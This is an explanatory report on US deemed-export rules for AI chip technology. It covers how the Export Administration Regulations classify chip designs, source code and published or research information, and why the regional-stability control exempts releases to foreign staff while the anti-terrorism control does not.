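# Deemed exports of AI chip technology: when US export rules require a licence for foreign staff, and why regional-stability and anti-terrorism controls treat them differently

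## What a deemed export is and how the control list works

A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. US law counts the release as an export to that person's own country, even though nothing crosses a border. A company that needs a government licence to email a chip design to Tehran may therefore also need one to show the design to an Iranian engineer in its Texas office. The rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover US exports of civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations. According to the BIS guidance page *Deemed Exports*, typical users of deemed-export licences are universities, research institutions, and biochemical,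 medical and computer companies.

The Bureau of Export Administration, BIS's predecessor, wrote the deemed export rule into the EAR in March 1994. Its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1994) presented the change as codifying a "long standing interpretation" and bringing the EAR into line with the State Department's arms-export rules. The agency did not ask for public comment first, on the ground that it was imposing no new control. The worry behind the rule dates from the Cold War, when the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to the communist countries through a committee called COCOM. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2006) describes a fear that a citizen of an Eastern Bloc country would learn enough about a controlled item for that country to copy it.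 Someone who works with the item every day is well placed to learn this, even if the item never leaves the United States.

### How an item comes to need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, in the text current on 17 August 2026, sets out which items are "subject to the EAR". These include everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made products that contain US components or are made in factories built on US technology. Some information is excluded, chiefly published information and the results of fundamental research. Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that an item needs a licence, and much of what is covered leaves the country without one.

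The exporter next classifies the item using BIS's Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entry for the most powerful AI chips is 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics, the A for physical goods, and the last three digits identify the entry. Software entries have a D as the second character and technology entries an E. "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as a circuit layout or the recipe for a manufacturing step. The information needed to develop or make a 3A090 chip falls under 3E001. An item that is subject to the EAR but has no entry on the list is labelled EAR99, and usually needs no licence unless the customer, use or destination is itself restricted.

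Two files can carry the same code, such as 3E001, and need licences for different countries, because the code covers technology for many kinds of chips and for the machines that make chips. BIS therefore writes "3E001 (for 3A090)" in part 734 when it means AI chip technology alone.

They differ in their reasons for control. Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons, including national security (NS), regional stability (RS), nuclear nonproliferation (NP) and anti-terrorism (AT). A reason for control is the policy ground on which BIS restricts the item, but in practice it is used to look up which countries the item needs a licence for. Most reasons have one or more columns in the Commerce Country Chart, a table with a row for each country. A mark where the column meets the row means that an export to that country needs a licence.

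In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742* (text current on 17 January 2026), an export to a given country can need a licence under one column but not under another. Items in the first column for chemical and biological weapons need a licence for every destination, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The second column for chemical and biological weapons exempts members of the Australia Group, governments that coordinate their controls on such items. The second column for nuclear nonproliferation covers only China, Macau and one of the EAR's country groups.

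For AI chips, BIS names the destinations in the regulations themselves instead of relying on a column. It rewrote that list on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the chips and the related software and technology have since needed a licence for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which together include China, and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The requirement for those five countries excludes customers headquartered in the United States.

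An entry with several reasons for control needs a separate check for each, and one match is enough to require a licence. According to part 742, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application under every policy that applies and grants the licence only if it passes them all. These separate checks produce most of the odd results in the treatment of foreign staff, because BIS can lift one reason for control in a given situation and leave the others in force.

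An exporter that would otherwise need an individual licence may be able to use a licence exception, a standing permission in the EAR, if it meets the exception's conditions. Separate parts of the EAR restrict particular customers and end uses regardless of the control list, and the embargoes on Cuba and Iran cover more than the listed items.

### What counts as a release

For a deemed export the procedure is the same, except that the "destination" is a person's country. Under § 734.13(a)(2) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, a deemed export is the release or other transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The definition expressly excludes object code. A skilled reader can learn how a program works from its source code, the version programmers write, but can learn far less from object code, the compiled version that a machine runs.

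The definition also leaves out goods. Giving an engineer from any country a 3A090 chip to plug into a test board in California is not a deemed export, however strictly BIS controls shipments of the same chip abroad. Encryption software has its own definition of export, which covers sending the code out of the country or transferring it to a foreign embassy or affiliate, but not showing it to a foreign colleague.

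These definitions come from the August 2026 text. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since amended part 734 through its 19 November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes one change to that part, the removal of § 734.9(l), a provision on AI model weights. That removal does not change the meaning of "export" or "release".

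Under § 734.15, a release happens when a foreign person inspects something, visually or otherwise, and the inspection reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges technology or source code with a foreign person in speech or writing. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the rule that gave the section its present form, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that seeing a piece of equipment briefly does not necessarily teach the viewer how to develop or produce it. An engineer who studies a chip tester's test program has very likely received technology or source code, but a visitor who only walks past the tester probably has not.

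Showing a colleague how to run a controlled process can be a release, but only if the colleague sees or hears something that reveals technology. People sometimes list this kind of practice as a separate form of release, and in 2015 BIS proposed a paragraph for it, to cover Americans abroad who apply experience gained at home in a way that reveals controlled technology to foreign colleagues. BIS dropped the paragraph from the final rule because it had concluded that inspection and exchange already covered the case.

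The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, so a foreign employee whose account could open a folder of chip designs on a shared drive has not received them until they open the files. Under § 734.15(b), whoever used the password is then responsible, whether or not they knew the files held controlled technology. An employer who hands over a password knowing that it will lead to an unauthorised release still needs the same authorisation as for handing over the files. A company that leaves its chip designs open to all staff avoids a release only as long as no foreign employee opens them.

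When the Bureau of Industry and Security created the AI chip entries in October 2022, some foreign engineers already knew technology that had just become controlled. The bureau's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) said that a person who had lawfully received technology before the new entries took effect needed no new licence for it, since the person retains the knowledge anyway. Different controlled technology does need new authorisation, even if it falls under the same ECCN, so a past release of some 3E001 technology does not authorise the release of other technology under 3E001.

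The EAR also limit what counts as "use" of an item, defining it as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended changing that "and" to "or", but the Bureau of Industry and Security refused in 2006. It held that all six activities must be present, because only the whole set would teach someone enough to replicate the item or improve its performance. With "or", it argued, a student could trigger a licence requirement merely by operating a laboratory instrument. This argument follows from the control's Cold War purpose, which was to stop copying. The limit does not apply to information about how to design or manufacture a chip, because development and production are separate grounds of control.

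### Whose country counts

The rule covers only foreign persons, a term that excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green card holders) and "protected individuals", a category in immigration law that includes refugees and people granted asylum. Everyone else is a foreign person, including an engineer on a temporary work visa and a doctoral student on a student visa, however long they have lived in the country. An employer can show controlled chip technology to a Chinese citizen with a green card just as it can to a US citizen.

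Under § 734.13(b) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, a release to a foreign person is deemed an export to their "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". Birthplace is irrelevant, so an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. So does a Chinese citizen who has since become a permanent resident of Canada, even if they still hold a Chinese passport. A Canadian who later takes Iranian citizenship counts as Iranian. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern arms exports, are stricter. They treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever been a citizen or currently holds permanent residency.

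The 1994 rule referred to the foreign national's "home country or countries". The plural stayed in the EAR until 2016, when BIS wrote into the text its existing policy of looking at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. BIS also replaced "foreign national" with "foreign person" at that time, without changing the rule's scope. Its guidance page on deemed exports still refers to a person's "country or countries of nationality", but the regulation is binding and uses the singular.

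The inspector general's 2004 report also recommended using a person's country of birth to decide whether a licence is needed, because under the existing policy people from countries of concern could get access to controlled technology by gaining citizenship or residency in another country. BIS asked for comments and received 311, and almost all of those that addressed the idea opposed it. Companies warned that sorting employees by birthplace could break anti-discrimination and privacy laws in the United States and abroad. Universities feared that foreign researchers would go elsewhere. Several commenters pointed out that the inspector general had found no case of controlled "use" technology passing illegally to a foreign national.

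The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept its existing test rather than adopt the birthplace proposal, reasoning that people declare an affiliation when they take a new citizenship or permanent residency, but not by being born somewhere. I find this a convincing answer to the proposal but a less convincing account of security risk, because a recent residence permit may reveal little about whom a person works with or owes favours to. BIS seems to partly accept this point, since an exporter can ask it to decide where a person's stronger ties lie when their status is uncertain. It then considers family, professional, financial and employment connections.

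Permanent residency is the less certain part of the test, because countries define it differently and an employer in the United States may struggle to establish whether a given permit qualifies. Four commenters raised such deemed-export problems before the 2016 rule, and two suggested switching to "legal residency" or writing criteria into the EAR. BIS agreed the comments had merit but judged the issues too wide-ranging to settle in that rule.

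In ordinary cases, though, the test is easy to apply. Suppose two engineers at an American chip company, one a citizen of China and the other a citizen of Iran, open the same file of 3A090 AI chip technology in the same office. According to an answer the Bureau of Industry and Security gave in January 2023, the company needs a licence only for the Iranian engineer, because the anti-terrorism control on the technology applies to deemed exports and the regional-stability control does not.

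## Which AI chip technology and source code is controlled, and which information is free to share

In its answer about the Chinese and the Iranian engineer, BIS assumes that the file they open contains technology for a 3A090 chip. An employer has to establish that first. The chip must be powerful enough to fall under 3A090, and the file must contain the specific know-how that makes it that powerful. Even then, anyone may share the contents if they are already public or come from open research.

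### Which chips count

The three paragraphs of 3A090 cover processors (.a and .b) and memory (.c). The thresholds here are as of 12 August 2026, from eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online edition of the list. The 19 November rule amended the list, but the changes described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary concern destinations, overseas data centres and chip factories, not the performance figures.

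For processors the list uses two measures. The first, total processing performance (TPP), measures speed:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural networks consist largely of this step. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Datasheets count one multiply-accumulate as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula, so TPP usually equals the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the example of a chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, which is a TPP of 4,800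 either way. If a chip's TPP differs between modes, the highest value counts.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Only dies with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that factories use for their most advanced chips, count towards the area.

| Paragraph | What it covers |
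|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP of 2,400 or more but below 4,800, with a density of 1.6 or more but below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 or more but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre |

The density thresholds extend the controls to small chips, because a buyer could otherwise wire several together to replace a large one. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 reaches a density of 5.92 if its die is no larger than about 270 square millimetres.

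Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor, is far above these thresholds. The datasheet for the server version lists 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. TPP is based on the speed without sparsity, which is half as high.

- TPP = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- Performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 mm² ≈ 19.4

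Both results are more than three times the thresholds in 3A090.a. The H200 has more memory but the same computing speed, so its TPP is the same. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that a TPP of 12 million equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or 16,000 per chip, which is close to the calculated figure.

In January 2026 BIS made it easier to get a licence to sell some of these chips to China. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming denial, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rule in the Federal Register names the H200 and its equivalents. It changed how BIS judges applications to ship chips, but the H200 is still a 3A090.a chip, and the technology for designing it still falls under 3E001.

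Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside 3A090.a and .b if their TPP is below 4,800. A gaming graphics card with a higher TPP falls under 3A090.a, although licence exceptions may allow its export.

Paragraph .c covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. It does not cover memory packaged with a processor if processing is the package's main function. The paragraph therefore affects staff most at companies that design or make the memory.

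A contract chip factory may not know a design's TPP. Under a note to 3A090.a, factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a 3A090.a data-centre chip until they can show otherwise, for example with a statement from an approved designer. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption. The note covers shipments, but a factory that must treat a customer's chip as 3A090.a has little basis for treating that chip's design files as uncontrolled.

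### Computers and the ".z" entries

Most AI chips reach customers inside servers. ECCN 4A090 covers computers, assemblies and components that contain a chip meeting the 3A090.a or .b limits. Other products that contain such chips already fall under a different entry because of another feature. A server with strong encryption, for example, belongs under 5A002. In its October 2023 rule, BIS (2023) added paragraphs ending in .z to nine entries for versions that contain AI chips. These replaced a phrase about any other item that met the performance limits, which exporters had to interpret themselves.

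The .z paragraphs matter for staff because the related technology can fall under an unfamiliar code. eCFR's *Regional stability* (text of 8 June 2026) lists 5E002 and 5E992, the technology entries for encryption products, among its AI chip items, alongside 3E001 and 4E001. An employer that checks its files only against 3E001 could miss the design documents for an encrypted AI server.

### The software and technology entries

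Four entries do most of the work for staff who handle AI chip designs. The table gives only the part of each that concerns AI chips and the computers built with them:

| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3D001 | Software specially designed to develop or produce 3A090 chips |
| 4D090 | Software specially designed or modified to develop or produce 4A090 computers |
| 3E001 | Technology for developing or producing 3A090 chips |
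| 4E001 | Technology for developing, producing or using 4A090 computers |

The EAR define "development" as all stages before serial production, including design research, design analysis, layouts, assembling and testing prototypes, and turning design data into a product. "Production" covers the manufacturing stages, including product engineering, assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance. Together, the two terms cover nearly all the work of a chip company's engineers.

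Neither 3D001 nor 3E001 covers the use of a 3A090 chip, so a manual on programming the chip is not 3E001 technology. 4E001 does cover the use of a computer, but "use" requires all six activities in its definition, and instructions for installing and running an AI server cover only two.

Engineers describe a chip's logic in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which sets out how signals move between the chip's storage elements on each clock tick. Although RTL is written as code, it is most naturally read as technology under 3E001, because it describes a circuit for someone to build. The control list's notes call RTL a "design abstraction". The software entry, 3D001, fits the programs engineers use to design chips, such as a simulator that a company wrote for its next AI chip.

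Whether RTL counts as technology or source code makes little difference, because showing either to a foreign colleague can be a deemed export. The classification matters more for files that only a machine can read. A foreign employee can run a compiled simulator without any release, because it is object code. A chip's final layout is also a binary file, but the object-code exclusion does not apply because the layout is a drawing of the chip, not a program.

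### What "required" leaves out

3E001 covers technology "according to the General Technology Note", which is at the end of the control list. The note limits the control to technology "required" to develop or produce the controlled item. Under the EAR's definition, technology is required only if it is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance.

In the definition's example, BIS controls a product only if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Production methods A, B and C together allow at most 399 megahertz, and adding D and E raises the speed to 400. Only D and E are "required" and therefore controlled, even though nobody could make the product without A, B and C.

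Much of what a chip engineer knows is like A, B and C. Logic design, the standard ways of checking that signals arrive on time, the use of commercial design tools and textbook multiplier circuits apply to chips of every speed, so an employer can teach them to any colleague without releasing 3E001 technology for AI chips. Information about some parts of an AI chip also falls outside the test. The H100's video-decoding circuits add nothing to its TPP, so a file about the video decoder alone reveals nothing required for the controlled performance. By contrast, the design of the units that do the matrix arithmetic, and of the on-chip network that supplies them with data, is clearly required.

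The test is harder to apply to TPP than to a clock speed because TPP is a sum. Suppose a company puts 20 copies of an arithmetic unit in a gaming chip with a TPP of 2,000, and 160 copies in a data-centre chip with a TPP of 16,000. The company could argue that the unit's design is like method A, since an uncontrolled product also uses it, and that only the know-how for combining 160 copies is "required" technology. BIS could reply that the units perform every operation that TPP counts. It could add that, under the definition, required technology "may be shared by different products", and that the General Technology Note keeps it controlled even when someone applies it to a lesser product.

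BIS has the stronger argument if the unit was developed in the data-centre project, and the company has the stronger one if the unit was an ordinary gaming design that the company later copied in large numbers. A company that wants certainty can ask BIS to classify the technology. Until BIS answers, it is safer to treat the unit's design as 3E001.

Technology that does not meet the test can still fall under another entry. 3E991 covers technology for the ordinary electronics in entry 3A991, and BIS controls that technology only for anti-terrorism reasons. Separate entries cover technology for certain fast processor cores and for gate-all-around transistors, the newest transistor design, and sharing some of it with Chinese nationals requires a licence.

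### Sorting typical materials

The table applies these tests to materials that a chip company or AI laboratory might hold. "Controlled" means that the material falls under one of the AI chip entries if it is unpublished. It does not mean that every foreign colleague needs a licence to see it.

| Material | Position | Why |
|---|---|---|
| RTL code for the arithmetic units of a data-centre AI chip | Controlled, 3E001 | Design data for the part that produces the TPP |
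| Layout file for the same chip | Controlled, 3E001 | "Layouts" are part of development |
| Source code of a simulator or test program written for the chip | Controlled, 3D001 | Specially designed for development or production |
| RTL code for a unit shared with an uncontrolled chip | Doubtful | Depends on how to read "required" |
| A factory's process design kit | Usually not 3E001, but doubtful if it has certain libraries | A note to the technology entries exempts most kits |
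| Compiler source code for an unreleased chip | Doubtful | May help to develop the chip, or reveal its design |
| Compiler source code and kernels for a chip on sale | Usually not controlled | They serve the chip's users |
| Model training code | Not controlled as chip technology | Contains no chip design |
| Public datasheet | Free to share | Published |

Layout files cause confusion because of a note under the gate-all-around entry. According to eCFR, that entry does not control chip designs such as layout files in GDSII, the standard format for sending a design to a factory. The note applies only to that entry, which covers know-how used inside the wafer factory, and 3E001 has no equivalent. The regional-stability rule also supports reading 3E001 to include finished designs. One of its paragraphs in eCFR applies to 3E001 technology for producing AI chips when a Chinese-headquartered company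 has created that technology with US software, and design files are the obvious product of chip-design software.

A process design kit contains the rules and models that a designer needs to make a chip at a particular factory. The note to the technology entries exempts these kits from 3E001 unless they include libraries implementing functions or technologies for items under 3A001, an older entry for high-performance electronics. Whatever a kit's export status, the factory's confidentiality agreement often limits who may see it.

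The compiler is the hardest software to classify. It translates a programmer's code into instructions for the chip, and once the chip is on sale, users rely on it to run their programs. But chip companies write much of the compiler before the chip exists and run it with a simulator to choose the final design's memory size and data path width. At that stage it is a development tool, and BIS could regard it as specially designed for developing the chip. The source code can also contain tables of unannounced details, such as how long each unit takes to finish an operation. A few such numbers would rarely be enough to reproduce the chip's performance, but a full description of how the hardware schedules its work could be.

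Kernels are the short routines that carry out matrix multiplication and similar steps on the chip. They show how to use the hardware efficiently, but reading every kernel for the H100 would not teach an engineer how to design the chip. The firmware built into the chip is closer to the hardware, so an employer should review it case by case, as with an early compiler.

Training code specifies the model's structure, the data it is trained on and how its parameters change. It contains no information about how to make chips, even if it runs on thousands of them. For a time the control list had an entry for model weights, 4E091, which covered the trained parameters of the most powerful unpublished models but not the code that trained them. The November 2026 rule removed that entry, according to Holland & Knight.

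### Using a controlled chip in the United States

A foreign researcher who trains a model on H200s in a US data centre sees a programming interface, running times, memory use and error messages. None of this shows how to design or make the chip, so there is no release of chip technology, even if the researcher also handles the hardware.

The November rule controls shipments of chips, although some people have taken it to control computing time itself. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new § 744.24 requires a licence to send chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, or in Macau. The rule covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not apply to a chip that stays in the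 United States. It also depends on where the customer company is headquartered, not on the user's nationality. A Chinese doctoral student using a US university's cluster is therefore outside the rule, though logging in from abroad raises separate questions.

Using a chip becomes a release of technology when someone explains the hardware in more depth. If a foreign customer's program fails and the chipmaker's engineer shows the customer the chip's unpublished RTL code to explain why, the engineer has released 3E001 technology, even though both were only trying to get a training run to finish.

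### Published information

Published information is not subject to the EAR at all, so no reason for control applies and an Iranian engineer may see it as freely as a Canadian. BIS rewrote § 734.7, which defines the term, in 2016, and part 734 still had this exclusion in the text of August 2026. Technology or software is published when someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. The section's examples include:

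- subscriptions that anyone may buy
- libraries open to the public
- unlimited distribution at a conference that the interested public can attend
- posting on a public website

Information can count as published even if people must pay for it, but not if they are restricted from passing it on. A chipmaker's programming guide is published if it is on the company's open website, but not if it is sent to 500 customers under a confidentiality agreement. The confidential guide may still need no licence, because it deals only with use of the chip.

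The section also covers some work before it is public. An author may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal editors, reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, if the author intends to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it. The section does not cover a draft that an engineer circulates among colleagues with no plan to publish it, or work whose author's employer has not yet decided whether to allow publication.

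Patents and published patent applications are also free to share, as is what a university teaches in a catalogue course or its teaching laboratory. These exclusions cover most of what a new chip engineer learns before joining a company. The main exception is encryption software, some of which remains subject to the EAR even when published, unless its source code is publicly available under the conditions in § 742.15. For non-standard cryptography, those conditions include notifying the government by email.

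The exclusion covers only public information. Nvidia's datasheet is free to share, as are the TPP figures anyone can calculate from it, but publishing a summary of a chip does not make the chip's design free to share.

### Fundamental research

Under § 734.8, technology or software that arises during or results from fundamental research is not subject to the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. Since 2016 the section has not depended on where the work takes place, so company and university research can both qualify, but only if the researchers are free to publish.

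Under the section, work counts as intended for publication to the extent that the researchers are free to publish it. A half-finished circuit in a laboratory's private folder can therefore qualify before anyone has written a paper about it. Once the researchers, the university or a company decides to keep it confidential, the technology is subject to the EAR and the usual classification applies.

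Sponsors often ask to see results before publication. A review to protect patent rights does not affect the exclusion if it causes only a temporary delay, nor does a review to check that the paper does not disclose confidential information the sponsor supplied. If researchers give a sponsor the right to refuse publication, the exclusion does not cover the affected work, even if the sponsor never objects, because the researchers are not free to publish it. The work can qualify later, once the restriction expires or the sponsor gives it up.

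The exclusion also covers only the results of the research. If a company gives a university team unpublished details of its next AI chip, those details remain controlled when a foreign member of the team reads them, even if the team is free to publish everything it discovers using them. This limit is probably the most important one for chip research, because academic groups depend heavily on files from industry.

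### A university chip and an open-source design

If a professor in the United States runs a project to design a processor for neural networks with doctoral students from China and Iran, the performance thresholds probably settle most of the licensing question. A research chip that nobody designs or markets for data centres falls under 3A090.a only if its TPP is 4,800 or more, which means 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion, and a student chip of a few square millimetres typically reaches a tiny fraction of that. The RTL code for such a chip is not AI chip technology under 3E001, though an entry with lighter controls may still cover it.

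If the group instead writes a generator, a program that produces RTL code for a chip of any chosen size, the output at the largest setting might describe a chip that exceeds the threshold. The group then has good reason to rely on § 734.8. If no contract restricts publication, the generator's source code and output are free to share within the laboratory.

The professor would still need to check three kinds of material. The research exclusion does not cover a process design kit from a factory, because the kit is an input, but the exemption for such kits may. A chip company's confidential design data for a 3A090 part is also an input, and it is controlled, so the university would need a licence before showing it to the Iranian student. If the group founds a start-up and decides to keep an improved version of the generator private, that version loses the exclusion on the day of the decision,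 but the published version stays free to share.

If an open-source hardware project puts the complete RTL code of an AI accelerator on a public website and lets everyone copy it, the code is published, so the project does not need the research exclusion to share it. This is true even if the design has a TPP of 20,000 and a company runs the project only for commercial reasons. Engineers of any nationality may then study the code and discuss it with each other.

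Projects like this often keep part of the work private. The public code may omit the layout for a particular factory, because that file contains the factory's confidential data. Some companies develop the next version in a closed repository and publish it when it is finished. Until then, even if the company has promised to publish, an Iranian employee's access to the repository counts as a release under the EAR, unless the work qualifies as fundamental research. The same rule applies to a private fork, which is a copy of the public code that a company has modified for its own chip. The EAR treat a modified item as a new item, so the company's unpublished changes need their own classification.

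Contributors can also release technology by talking. A maintainer who answers a foreign contributor's question from the public code releases nothing controlled. But if the chip is above the thresholds, an explanation of how the unpublished layout reaches its speed is 3E001 technology, even though the rest of the project is open.

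## The regional-stability control and its exclusion for deemed exports

BIS's answer about the Chinese and the Iranian engineer depends on one sentence in § 742.6, the EAR's regional-stability section. Paragraph (a)(6) requires licences for AI chips and the technology behind them, but under subparagraph (iv) those requirements "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports". A deemed reexport is a release outside the United States to a national of a third country, for example when an American company's Toronto office shows a design to a Chinese engineer on a Canadian work permit.

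The exclusion in paragraph (a)(6) does not extend to all regional-stability controls. In the text of 8 June 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 742.6 Regional stability* has no such exclusion in paragraph (a)(1). That paragraph covers items in the first regional-stability column of the Country Chart and requires a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Paragraph (a)(10), on some newer chip and quantum technology, has a narrower exclusion that leaves out many Chinese nationals. An employer who sees "RS" beside an entry on the control list therefore has to check which paragraph applies.

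### What paragraph (a)(6) requires

The table follows the June 2026 text, which the November rule has since amended.

| Subparagraph | Items | Destinations that need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| (i)(A) | Certain chipmaking machines, the software in 3D992 and the technology in 3E992 | Macau and Country Group D:5 |
| (i)(B) | High-bandwidth memory (3A090.c) and its 3D001 software and 3E001 technology | Macau and Country Group D:5 |
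| (ii) | 3E001 technology for producing AI chips, if a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country developed it with software subject to the EAR | Any country outside Groups A:5 and A:6, when the technology leaves Macau or a D:5 country |
| (iii)(A) | 3A090.a chips, the computers and .z products at the same level, and their software and technology | Every country |
| (iii)(B) | The same range of items at the 3A090.b level | Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except countries also in A:5 or A:6 |

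Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups D:1 and D:4 list countries that raise national-security and missile-technology concerns, respectively, and A:5 and A:6 list allies and partners. Hong Kong counts as part of China under these rules, but Macau is a separate destination, so the text names it each time.

Subparagraph (ii) applies when a chip design leaves China. If a Shanghai company designs an AI chip with American software and sends the layout to a factory in Vietnam, it needs a US licence. Showing the layout to a Vietnamese engineer in the Shanghai office would be a deemed reexport, for which subparagraph (iv) removes the licence requirement.

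The paragraphs on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory each have their own exclusion for deemed exports, although subparagraph (iv) already covers both. The duplicates have no effect while (iv) is in force. If BIS deleted only (iv), an American memory maker would still need no regional-stability licence to share its memory technology with a Chinese engineer, but a company that designs AI processors would need one to share its own.

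### A Chinese engineer in California

Suppose a Chinese citizen on a temporary work visa designs circuits for an American company in California. She opens the unpublished RTL code for the arithmetic units of a data-centre processor with a TPP of 16,000. The company can work out whether it needs a licence as follows:

1. The chip falls under 3A090.a because its TPP is above 4,800. The code is 3E001 technology, and neither the exclusion for published information nor the one for fundamental research applies.
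2. The engineer has no green card and is not a refugee or asylee, so she is a foreign person. Her most recent citizenship is Chinese.
3. When she opens the file, the company releases the technology to her, and US law treats the release as an export to China.
4. Subparagraph (iii)(A) requires a licence to export 3E001 technology for a 3A090.a chip to China.
5. Subparagraph (iv) removes that requirement because the export is a deemed export.
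6. The company checks for other grounds. The anti-terrorism control does not cover China. The engineer is not on any restricted-party list, and the company knows of no prohibited end use.

The company needs no licence, but only because of step 5. The file is still controlled, and opening it is an export. For a 3A090.b chip, step 4 would use subparagraph (iii)(B), and for high-bandwidth memory (i)(B), with the same result. If the company emailed the file to her while she was visiting Shanghai, the exclusion would not apply, because the file itself would have left the country.

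### How the exclusion got there

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the control in October 2022 through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The rule added § 742.6(a)(6), which required licences to send AI chips, the computers containing them, and the associated software and technology to China. One sentence in the rule's preamble states that the new requirements do not apply to deemed exports. The exclusion was then at (a)(6)(ii), according to answers BIS published in January 2023. That month BIS extended the controls to Macau.

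BIS reviewed most licence applications under a presumption of denial. If the requirement had applied to deemed exports, American companies would probably have had to take many of their Chinese engineers off AI chip projects.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the requirement to many more countries from 17 November 2023. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) lists 45 destinations for AI chips and their technology, including Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. BIS kept the exclusion, although it asked for public comments on deemed exports. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory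 in a new paragraph with its own exclusion for deemed exports.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country. According to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025), the rule aimed to limit large clusters of chips to destinations with a low risk of diversion or misuse. In the 4 February 2025 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, the worldwide licence requirement is at (a)(6)(iii)(A) and the exclusion for deemed exports is at (a)(6)(iv).

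On paper, the worldwide requirement made the exclusion matter to far more people. Without the exclusion, an American chipmaker would have needed a licence, or a licence exception, to show a 3A090.a design to a British or Canadian engineer as well as to a Chinese one. The AI Diffusion Rule also introduced a control on AI model weights, with an exclusion that covered only permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in listed countries. BIS kept the broader exclusion for chip technology, which suggests a deliberate choice, though nothing in the text proves it.

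BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the worldwide requirement remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says the requirements in force during that time covered shipments to about 40 countries, plus shipments anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. Neither the non-enforcement decision nor the January 2026 change in how BIS reviews some applications for China affected the exclusion for deemed exports. Its wording was the same in June 2026 as in February 2025.

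### The rule of 19 November 2026

The November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and replaced its worldwide requirement with the list of countries given earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security did this partly by amending § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)(1), which now contains the requirement for the five countries the Bureau added, including Indonesia and Brazil. Holland & Knight report a separate requirement in § 742.6 for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only pre-approved entities.

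The latest text confirming the exclusion is dated 8 June 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the sentence is still at (a)(6)(iv) after the November amendments. BIS's summary of the rule does not mention deemed exports.

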